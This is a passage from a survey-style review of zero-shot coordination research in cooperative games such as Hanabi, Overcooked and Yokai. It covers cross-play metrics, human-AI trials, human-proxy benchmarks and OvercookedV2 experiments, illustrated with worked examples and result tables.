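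To check the procedure, they ranked five training methods by their scores with human partners and compared this ranking with the rankings from three artificial pools. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical.

| Kitchen layout | Partners chosen by ZSC-Eval | Human proxies | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

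The human proxies are programs trained to imitate people. ZSC-Eval's partners match or beat them on both layouts, but the evidence is weak because the ranking covers only five methods. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking that short lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90.

The procedure also showed that, compared with the best responses, existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, which a raw average could miss. Training with a larger population also helped less with the experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training populations contained too few kinds of skilled partner.

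Designers still have to decide which events a partner might care about, and can't list every one. A pool built this way covers the differences they thought of, which may not include those that matter with a real partner.

### When players know slightly different games

All these tests assume that every agent trained on exactly the game it will play. The assumption holds in Hanabi, because the rules are fixed and public. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) gives the contrasting example of rescue robots from several manufacturers at the site of an earthquake. The robots may have different sensors and models of the site, so none can assume that the others see the situation as it does.

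An invented game shows why this matters. Two players score only if they pull the same one of three levers. Both know that the safe lever is worth 0.6. Lever A is worth 0.9 and lever B is worth 0.85, but each player has only an imprecise estimate of those two values. If the estimates were exact, both would pull A and score 0.9. If each player instead has a 70% chance of ranking A above B, independently of the other, and both trust their own estimates, they agree on A 49% of the time and on B 9% of the time. Their average score is then about 0.52, less than the 0.6 they would get by both pulling the safe lever.

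Anwar and colleagues call the general case noisy zero-shot coordination. The true game is drawn at random from a known range, and each player sees a separate, distorted description of it. The players know how likely each game is and what kinds of distortion can occur, but not which description their partner received.

The researchers show that this problem is equivalent to ordinary zero-shot coordination in a larger game. The true game becomes part of the hidden state, and each player's description a private observation, like a hand of cards that only its holder can see. Existing methods then work unchanged. For example, Other-Play can train agents across many games and descriptions while shuffling whatever is symmetric.

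Anwar and colleagues report that agents trained this way can coordinate with new partners despite the distortions, while ordinary zero-shot training may fail. Under their approach, players no longer need common knowledge of the exact game, but they still need common knowledge of the range of possible games and the kinds of error each player may make.

### Learning a partner's habits

A player who meets an unfamiliar convention can also try to learn it. Zero-shot tests give no credit for this over a series of games, so Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, tested how quickly Hanabi agents improve with a new partner. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points an agent loses while it learns:

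Regret after T games = T × C − the sum of the scores in those games

C is the best possible score with that partner, which the researchers set to 25. An agent that scores 5, 15 and 20 in its first three games has a regret of 75 − 40 = 35. An agent can keep its regret low by starting well, learning quickly, or both.

Nekoei and colleagues require partners to be both strong and diverse. A strong partner can score well with at least one other agent. The researchers measure diversity by dividing the partners' average cross-play score with one another by 25 and subtracting the result from 1. If the partners average 5 points together, their diversity is 0.8.

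In one test, five kinds of agent, including ones trained with Off-Belief Learning and plain independent Q-learning, continued to train with partners whose policies stayed fixed. All five needed millions of games to adapt well to partners trained by other methods, whereas Bard and colleagues' ad hoc challenge allows an agent to watch only ten games.

With the most varied partners, Off-Belief Learning and independent Q-learning started at about the same score. Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, but Off-Belief Learning had overtaken it after 200,000. So Off-Belief Learning's skill at playing with similar agents it had just met did not help it learn faster with different ones. Its higher final score may be partly because the pool of partners included another Off-Belief agent.

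These agents had never practised adapting. They could change only through further training, so they were slow to adjust to a partner who, for example, used colour hints differently. Changing the training settings helped, but even the best versions needed at least thousands of games to adapt.

An agent can adapt much faster if it learns to use what it has already seen without changing its network. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number or decline to guess. He gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. Afterwards he sees the correct answer.

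Suppose Alice uses a different signal for each number, and Bob doesn't know her code. If he never learns from the answers, his best policy is to decline every time, which scores 0. If he remembers each signal's meaning and guesses only when he has seen the signal before, he averages about 12 points out of 16.

The researchers nevertheless found that a single agent trained with many different Alices tends to settle on one general policy instead of learning to adapt, and that this gets worse as the number of Alices grows. Their method trains a separate specialist for each group of similar partners, then chooses among the specialists by observing how a new partner behaves. It kept its ability to adapt as the pool of partners grew, but it relies on the new partner resembling one of the groups from training.

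### What success with each kind of partner shows

| Partner | What a high score shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent or its training partner | The pair has an effective joint policy | Whether anyone else could follow it |
| Another run of the same program | The policy does not depend on the chance events of one run | Whether the program gives every run the same private habits |
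| Another implementation of the same method | The method tolerates differences in code and settings | Whether agents trained by other methods would be compatible |
| Agents from other methods | The agent's signals work beyond its own method | Whether the methods in the pool are close relatives |
| Self-play agents not built for strangers | The agent copes with partners that rely on private codes, or happens to share their codes | Whether a low score is the agent's fault or the partner's |
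| Rule-based programs | The agent can work with conventions that people wrote down | Whether it can handle conventions outside the pool |
| Partners trained with varied preferences | The agent can respond in several different ways | Whether the designers thought of the differences that matter |
| Partners with a different description of the game | The agents can coordinate without exact shared knowledge | Whether they can cope with errors of an unexpected kind |
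| An unfamiliar partner over repeated games | The agent can learn a partner's habits | Whether it learns fast enough to be useful |
| A human proxy | The agent can play with a program that imitates recorded human play | Whether people would respond as the program does |
| People | The agent can play with people like those in the test | Whether it would do as well with people of different skill or habits |

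## What happens when the partner is a person?

The 2,040 games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed come from the earliest large trial of Hanabi agents with human partners, which Eger and colleagues published in 2017. In each game, the person was randomly paired with one of three hand-written programs. Outer plays cards that the available information shows are safe, and gives hints that reveal a lot about the person's hand. Intentional picks an action for the person to take, then looks for a hint that will lead to it. Full chooses hints in the same way and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

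The table compares the three programs.

| Partner | Hinted cards that were playable | Person's plays that failed | Person's plays that failed right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 43.5% | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| Intentional | 59.3% | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Full | 57.4% | 14.4% | 7.6% |

Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other programs' hints did, but people played much worse with Outer. They seem to have taken each hint as advice to play a card, and Outer's hints were often bad advice when read that way. Under strict scoring, teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. Two participants made more than half of the human plays, but people who played with more than one program showed the same pattern.

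People also seem to find this kind of hinting more human. In a 2019 study by Liang and colleagues, 41% of participants whose partner relied on implied meaning thought they were playing with a person, compared with 24% of those whose partner chose hints using a measure of uncertainty.

### The Other-Play trial

Hu and colleagues tested learned agents with people in 2020. They recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a SAD agent trained through ordinary self-play, in random order. The players knew nothing about the agents. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so a difficult shuffle affected both agents equally.

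People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They bombed out in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. If the agents were equally good, a result this favourable to Other-Play would occur about 0.4% of the time.

These averages use lenient scoring. Under the published rules, nine of the 20 games with the Other-Play agent would have scored zero, so its average could have been at most 13.75, even with perfect scores in the other 11. The self-play agent's average could have been at most 3.75.

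Hu and colleagues chose a self-play agent that played unusually well with other agents. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, about a point less than Other-Play agents of the type they tested. With people, it scored 6.6 points less than the Other-Play agent. Inter-seed cross-play had ranked the two agents correctly but gave little indication of how large the gap with people would be.

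For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* gives an average score of 15 for the best rule-based agent playing with people, and 17 for pairs of people on hanab.live, an online Hanabi site. These figures come from different groups of players, so they are only a rough guide to how well the Other-Play agent did.

### Why people can dislike a partner that scores well

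In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues recorded both the scores and people's opinions of their partners. They expected people to score higher with an Other-Play agent than with the rule-based SmartBot, and to prefer the Other-Play agent. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

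Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better player. Of the eight questions in the final survey, only the one about mental effort showed no clear preference.

With 87 games per agent, the trial could have missed a small difference in score. But the three people who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent all gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed, even though they scored lower with it. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

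One reason is that the score depends only on how the game ends, while a person sees every move. After the Other-Play agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some people gave up trying to work with it and then reported little mental effort, which would look like a good result if researchers looked only at that answer.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts save effort by recognising familiar situations, which stops working when they can't predict their partner's moves. Other-Play also assumes that its partner has prepared to play with strangers in the same way, but human players more often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

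People can also compensate for a partner's habits. Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, probably because the participants were learning. The agents' policies were fixed, so only the people could adapt to their partners. A good team score may therefore partly reflect the person's adaptation to the agent.

The trial compared only one learned agent with one rule-based agent, so it can't show that people dislike learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 241 people played eight games each. Other-Play again received low ratings, but Off-Belief Learning agents, which also learn without human data, were among the best rated. The team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent, and visibly irrational moves lowered an agent's ratings.

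*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires for studying such reactions. One measures how cooperative a partner seemed, for example whether it made its aims clear, and the other measures whether the player felt part of a team. In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The researchers expected the person to be rated highest and the Rainbow agent lowest, and they report that both questionnaires distinguished between better and worse partners.

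The students learned after the games, but before they filled in the questionnaires, whether their partner was human, so their opinions of AI in general could have affected how they rated the human partner relative to the agents. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the two agents. But the Rainbow agent had trained with only one partner, so it poorly represents methods designed for playing with unfamiliar partners.

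### Training on human games

Neither agent in the 2020 trial was trained on games played by people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. The players averaged 15.88 points in the games used for training. The researchers trained a network to predict each player's next move, a method called behavioural cloning. When the network played, it always made the move to which it assigned the highest probability, which removed many of the players' occasional mistakes. It averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself.

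The next step used reinforcement learning to train a policy to score as high as possible with this imitation of a person. The resulting policy, called a best response to behavioural cloning (BR-BC), averaged 23.19 with the imitation. But such a policy can learn to exploit quirks of the imitation network that people don't share.

To reduce this problem, Hu and colleagues developed piKL3, which keeps the agent close to human play. Its search gives each possible move a a weight proportional to

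π(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here π(a) is the probability of the move under a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate human play, and Q(a) is the score the agent expects if it makes that move. A higher λ keeps the agent closer to the reference policy. Suppose people would give a certain hint 60% of the time and play a certain card 30% of the time, but the agent expects playing the card to score one point more. At λ = 5, the hint has a weight of 0.60 and the play has a weight of 0.30 × e^0.2 = 0.37, so the agent gives the hint. At λ = 1, the play's weight rises to 0.30 × e = 0.82, so the agent plays the card.

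The method first generates human-like games at several values of λ and trains a network on them to represent partners of different strengths. It then trains a best response to these partners, again favoring moves people would make. During real games, it searches from the current position to avoid serious mistakes in situations that training did not cover.

The researchers recruited 56 people through Board Game Arena, Reddit, social media and two Discord communities. Each played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order of the games was random, and players could not chat. Random usernames and artificial delays helped hide which partners were agents. Games that ended in a bomb-out scored zero.

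| Participant's own skill level | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (2 people) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginner (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Experts played very well with one another and badly with beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which they can quickly recognise in each other's play. The agents had learned from a more varied group with fewer experts, and they played better with beginners and intermediate players than the experts did.

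piKL3's overall lead over the human experts is 2.6 points. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The difference between piKL3 and BR-BC is even smaller. There is stronger evidence that experts do better with each other than with BR-BC, since that difference is 6.2 points with a standard error of about 2.5.

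A second experiment compared the two agents in repeated games with experts, who knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with BR-BC. They got perfect scores in 32% of the games with piKL3 and 23% of those with BR-BC. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.097 for the averages and 0.058 for the perfect games).

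The first experiment also shows that testing an agent with an imitation of people can overestimate how well it will score with real people. BR-BC averaged 23.19 with the imitation it had trained with, but 16.73 with the 56 participants, a difference of about 6.5 points. Some of that difference may come from who took part, since the researchers also recruited outside Board Game Arena.

### A standard test with imitated people

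Trials with people are slow and expensive, and other researchers can't repeat them with the same players. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* offers four human proxies as a substitute, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

The designers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They first trained networks to predict the players' moves, as Hu and colleagues had done. These networks often failed in positions that were rare in the data. When three copies of the same network played together, they scored zero in about 71% of games.

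The designers then improved the imitations by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Training minimises

(1 − w) × the ordinary training loss + w × the distance from the imitation

The weight w was between 0.1 and 0.3. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the imitation gives each move and q is the probability that the new policy gives it. If the imitation gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a policy that chooses them equally often has a distance of 0.08, while one that makes the first move only 5% of the time has a distance of 1.50. The penalty is therefore small when the proxy moderately changes how often it makes each move, but large when it almost abandons a move that people favour.

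After this training, the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21. Each proxy scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. When the designers removed the penalty, the agents' scores soon collapsed, and the new strategies they slowly learned worked poorly with the proxies.

The designers run the proxies on their own server and do not release them, because a team with a copy of a proxy could train an agent to exploit the proxy's quirks, as BR-BC could do with the imitation. According to AH2AC2, the announcement of the challenge, teams register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The server shows the agent only what a player would see.

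The designers published 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They kept this number small to encourage methods that learn from little human data, because large collections of human behaviour don't exist for many real tasks. Teams can also enter a test in which the agent predicts people's moves in unpublished games.

### How the first agents scored

The table gives average scores with the proxies, with medians in brackets. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many self-play agents and with earlier, weaker versions of them. Here it used 36 agents at four stages of training, or 144 partners. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model released in early 2025, received the game state as text and had no special training in Hanabi.

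| Agent | Human games used | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 (22) | – |
| Best response to imitated play | public games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| The proxies' training method | public games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play (PPO) | none | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
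| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of conventions | none supplied | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none supplied | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Imitation alone | public games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| *For comparison: best response to imitated play* | *all games* | *22.59 (23)* | *18.80 (19)* |
| *For comparison: the proxies themselves* | *all games* | *22.76 (23)* | *20.86 (21)* |

The best two-player agent within the challenge's limits was the Off-Belief agent, which had used no human games. The designers couldn't test it with three players because they had no version trained for that game. The small public dataset was of limited use, especially in the three-player game, where a best response to imitated human play scored 11.89 with the public games and 18.80 with the full collection.

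Other-Play had a two-player median score of 19 but an average of 13.91. The gap suggests that many games went well but a substantial minority ended in a bomb-out. The lower average therefore reflects the damage from occasional misunderstandings more than the result of a typical game.

In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among the agents within the limits, but it played only 100 games instead of 1,000. Individual scores in Fukushima and colleagues' games between people had a standard deviation of 9.6. If DeepSeek-R1's scores varied as much, the standard error of its average over 100 games would be about one point, more than its 0.6-point lead over the next method.

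The designers ran all the agents on this initial leaderboard themselves, mostly with one selected or pre-trained agent per method. The results are therefore starting points for other teams and don't show the best each method could do.

### Do the proxies behave like people?

As evidence that their proxies remain human-like, the challenge's designers report that the proxies play well with the original imitations, predict human moves in unseen games about as well as the imitations do, and match the human games on two measures of style.

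In two-player games, a proxy's top choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, and its top two choices included that move 82% of the time. The proxies were only three to eight percentage points less accurate than the imitations. They gave hints about as often as people did (on 45% and 48% of the turns when a hint was possible, compared with 47% for people). When they played a card, hints had revealed almost exactly as much about its colour and rank as in the human games.

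The prediction test is the strongest of the three because it uses games that the imitations had not seen. Playing well with an imitation is weaker evidence, since each proxy started as a copy of an imitation and training kept it close to that imitation. The measures of style can't distinguish between conventions, because two teams can give the same number of hints and know the same amount about the cards they play, yet use their hints to mean different things.

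All this evidence also concerns games in which both players used familiar conventions, but the proxies' most important job is to respond to an agent that plays strangely. Their networks remember earlier moves in the same game, and the designers argue that this lets them take account of a partner with different conventions. The evidence doesn't show that they do so as people would. A person might ignore the partner's hints after two mistakes, or learn its habits over several games, as the participants in the 2021 trial may have done. The designers say the ultimate test is for people to play with the proxies.

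The proxies may also have trained on unusually successful games. About a fifth of the games between people that Fukushima and colleagues collected from hanab.live ended in a bomb-out, with about 9 points on the stacks. The two-player games used to train the proxies averaged 23.09 points, with a standard deviation of 2.16. The standard deviation would have been larger if more than about 2% of these games had ended near 9 points. Either these players failed far less often or the training data left out most failures, so the proxies represent people in games that went well.

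The few available comparisons between the proxies and real people are encouraging but rough. Other-Play ranks above ordinary self-play with the proxies, as it did in the club members' scores in 2020. Off-Belief Learning ranks above Other-Play with the proxies, and it was also rated higher in the 2025 experiment. But these trials used different versions of the agents, and the 2025 comparison relies on ratings rather than scores.

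### Whose conventions do they test?

Every game in the challenge's dataset follows the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies published by players on hanab.live, so the challenge may measure how well an agent fits one community. The designers argue that the data still contain a variety of styles, because players learn the conventions gradually and combine them in different ways.

That answers only part of the objection, because the variety is within one family of conventions. The two proxies for each game size also play well with each other, which suggests that their conventions are similar by the standard Bard and colleagues set for partner pools. A high score therefore shows that an agent is compatible with skilled H-Group players, but gives little evidence of how it would play with beginners or people who learned the game at home.

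Scores with imitations of another community differ considerably. According to Hu and colleagues' 2022 paper, methods that use no human data, including Off-Belief Learning, had averaged around 16 with an imitation of human players similar to the one made from Board Game Arena games. Off-Belief Learning averaged 21.04 with the hanab.live proxies. The comparison is inexact because the challenge's proxies had extra training to make them more reliable, which alone could explain much of the difference. But it shows that a score with "human-like partners" means little unless researchers also report whom the partners imitate.

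People's scores also depend on their partner's experience. In the 2022 trial, experts averaged 23.14 with other experts and 9.12 with beginners, a larger difference than any between the agents. Adding a second set of proxies, trained on games from less experienced players, would make the challenge a better test of play with people in general.

### Learning a convention or memorising a code

An agent that learns the H-Group conventions has learned a code, like the hat code. The main difference is that a community of people already uses the H-Group conventions. People who join hanab.live can study the same rules before they play, and they are still cooperating when they use them. Learning what a partner's signals mean is part of cooperating, even if the signals are arbitrary.

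But predicting people's moves accurately is not enough to play well with them. Imitation alone had the lowest error (0.86) of the agents within the limits in the challenge's two-player prediction test, yet it averaged only 2.12 points when playing with the proxies. Off-Belief Learning had a higher error (1.33) but averaged 21.04 points. The best response to imitated play had the highest error of the three (10.82) and still averaged 19.41. An agent needs to interpret its partner's signals and respond usefully, and it can do so without choosing the moves a person would.

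Agents can learn to infer more from hints than their literal content without copying people. Fukushima and colleagues also measured the convention gap, or how much less often plays fail than the literal hints predict, for Off-Belief agents that had never seen a human game. When these agents played with copies of themselves, the gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 19.9 at level 4, compared with about 26 in pairs of people. The level-4 agent in the challenge scored only about 1.5 points less than the best response trained on all the human games. An agent that has never studied the proxies' conventions therefore seems able to learn much of what it takes to play with them.

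Memorising conventions becomes a problem when a player applies one to a partner who doesn't follow it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, played a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. GPT 5.2 held a red 1 that it could play and a yellow 1 that the team no longer needed. An earlier hint had identified the yellow card as a 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted at 1s again, expecting its partner to see that the red card was the newly identified one.

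GPT 5.2 instead inferred that both cards were playable and chose the older one, the useless yellow 1. This inference follows the Good Touch principle, a convention widely used by experienced players of giving hints only about cards the team will eventually play. Gemini 3 Pro's hint had broken that principle. Each move was sensible under the rule that model was using, but neither model allowed for a partner using a different rule.

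One could test for this by pairing the same agent with proxies from two communities without telling it which community's proxy it is playing with. An agent that has memorised the H-Group conventions should do well with the hanab.live proxies and lose lives with the others. An agent that can recognise a partner's conventions should improve with both as it sees more of their play. An agent that does equally well with both from the first hint might just be avoiding conventions on which the two communities disagree.

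## Do results from Hanabi hold in other games?

Researchers used Hanabi to develop most methods for playing with strangers, so these methods may depend on features of that game, such as hints that are always true. In Overcooked, both players can see everything, yet agents still fail with strangers, often for a reason largely unrelated to private codes. In Yōkai, where hints can mislead, methods with near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi lose a large part of their score.

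### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study how agents play with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 steps. At every step, each cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever they are facing, for example by putting an onion on a counter.

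Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two, trained an imitation of human play on each half, and used one imitation as a training partner and the other as a human proxy for testing. Self-play agents made many soups with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match the score of a plain imitation. Agents that had trained with an imitation did much better. The pattern was the same in games with real people, but the differences were smaller.

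In one of the paper's examples, a pair can fail without misreading any signal. A person is standing near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, and the agent is facing a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the person seems to be going for a dish. An agent that expects its partner to play perfectly assumes the person will turn back for the onion, so it heads for a dish too.

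Overcooked has since become a standard test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers use it to study play with new partners.

### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

In Overcooked, a cook who can see the whole kitchen doesn't need hints from a partner. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines why agents from separate training runs do so badly together. The agents may have incompatible conventions. Alternatively, some runs may produce weak agents, or a new partner may lead an agent into situations it never met in training, where a neural network can behave senselessly.

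Gessler and colleagues saw signs of this when they played with the agents Carroll and colleagues had released. If a person left dishes on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even though it could still have made soup in the usual way.

A small game isolates the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* if the pet is a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 if it is a dog. If Alice presses button 3, for example, Bob sees bulb 6 for a cat or bulb 7 for a dog. The team gains 10 points if Bob names the pet correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong.

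An even number always means "cat", whichever button Alice prefers, so the players don't need to agree on a code. Even so, ten pairs trained in self-play succeeded with their own partners and failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random saw every bulb and got perfect scores with every Alice. This training would not help in Hu and colleagues' version of the game, where "on" can mean either pet.

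To separate the two causes in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained two groups of ten PPO agents for the same number of steps. The first group trained in ordinary self-play. At ten points during training, the agents in the second group played games in every pairing, and the researchers saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued training only with copies of itself, in games that started from randomly chosen saved states. The second group therefore practised in situations that arise with unfamiliar partners, without training with those partners.

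Each cell of the table gives the average self-play score followed by the average cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Ordinary self-play | With saved starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | the cooks easily collide | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | each cook is better placed for different jobs | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | the cooks can block each other's route | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
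| Forced Coordination | neither cook can make and serve soup alone | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them round | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Cross-play was already almost perfect in two kitchens. The saved states helped a great deal in the other three. Scores roughly doubled in Coordination Ring and more than doubled in Counter Circuit, and no pair still failed completely.

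Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states, and is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8 (before rounding). In Coordination Ring, however, a 71-point gap remained. Differences in skill may explain part of it, since in some runs the agents found a faster way of working, worth about 300 points, and in others they didn't. Clashing conventions may explain the rest.

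The experiment is also an imperfect control because the saved states come from the other agents' play. Training on them might lead agents in separate runs to develop similar habits, as well as broadening their experience. Researchers could check this by collecting the states from a different group of agents.

Still, researchers need this control before they attribute a cross-play gap to conventions. If cross-play scores recover when agents practise from the states that mixed pairs reach, unfamiliar states were the main problem. If scores don't recover, and the agents are all competent in self-play, they probably follow conflicting conventions.

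Forkel and colleagues also tested high entropy coefficients in Overcooked. Earlier studies had used 0.1 at most, but cross-play performance could keep improving up to 0.50. More random play discourages conventions, but it also exposes agents to more of the kitchen's possible states, so either effect could explain the improvement.

### Conventions when nothing is hidden

Players who can see everything may still have to choose between equally good plans. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined this in Coordination Ring, where cooks must agree on how to move to avoid bumping into each other. In a study with 25 people, the researchers asked whether their method worked because it had found one human-like convention or because it had covered more situations. An agent using the convention learned through ordinary self-play behaved well in 50% of the situations specific to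 a convention. The researchers concluded that an agent also needs to know other conventions.

Zhang and colleagues provide clearer evidence from a simpler task. Two agents move on a grid with two goals, and they score only if both go to the same goal and stay there. Agents trained in self-play with many different goal positions had no trouble with new positions. They did worse with new partners, because training on many positions could not teach them which goal an unfamiliar partner would choose. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with many partners.

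The same combination of varied environments and varied partners worked well in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agents trained with both varied kitchens and varied partners scored highest, although they had never trained in either test kitchen. The four kinds of agent trained without varied kitchens had practised in the test kitchens.

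### Adding hidden information to Overcooked

The original Overcooked also lacks chance events. A kitchen starts in the same state every time, so a pair can do well by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. OvercookedV2, a new version by Gessler and colleagues, can vary the starting positions and limit each cook's view to a set distance. It also adds ingredients and picks a recipe at random, which is shown on a display that only nearby cooks can see. The right soup earns 20 points, and the wrong one can lose 20.

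A cook who knows the recipe can signal it by leaving a particular ingredient on a counter or moving in a certain way, but this works only if the partner knows the code. In some kitchens, a cook can also give up points to press a button that displays the recipe for a while, which gives the partner grounded information.

Gessler and colleagues designed three types of kitchen to test different ways of sharing the recipe:

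- **Grounded Coordination:** One cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the soup. The button is available, so strangers can communicate at a price.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation:** There is no button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can try out signals and keep those that work.
- **Demo Cook:** There is neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

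The table gives self-play and cross-play scores for the simpler kitchen of each type. The Other-Play agents were trained with randomly relabelled recipe ingredients.

| Training | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol Formation | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| With saved starting states | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
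| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

In the first two kitchens, saved starting states left gaps of more than 170 points, far larger than any in the original game. Recordings of the games support the explanation that these agents' conventions clash. For example, self-play agents signalled by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and with unfamiliar partners they often stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup.

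The result was different in Demo Cook, where training with saved states raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar situations still caused much of the failure. Partners may also need less prior agreement about an ingredient in the pot than about one on a counter, because the one in the pot is already part of the soup. In the larger Demo Cook kitchen, agents trained the same way scored only 60 in cross-play, compared with 192 in self-play.

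Test-Time Protocol Formation is hard for any method that produces a fixed set of signals, because strangers have no reason to expect the same signals and have to establish a code during the game. None of the four methods did this well. Gessler and colleagues did not test Off-Belief Learning, but they expected it to struggle here too and to do well in Grounded Coordination by learning to press the button.

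Every player in Hanabi sees every move, but a cook with a limited view can lose sight of both the recipe and the partner, who may then change plans. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. In Counter Circuit, with a five-by-five-cell view, their agents averaged 402 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 350 for the better of two earlier methods.

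Yang and colleagues also checked whether the estimates affected play. In a similar cooking game, they blocked the estimates from reaching the part of the network that chooses actions. Scores fell, and they fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view.

### Yōkai

Yōkai, a card game by Julien Griffon for two to four players, combines hidden information with hints that may be wrong. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a test for agents. The published game has 16 cards in four colours, and a smaller version has nine cards in three colours. The cards start face down in a square. To win, the team must arrange them so that all cards of the same colour are connected along their sides.

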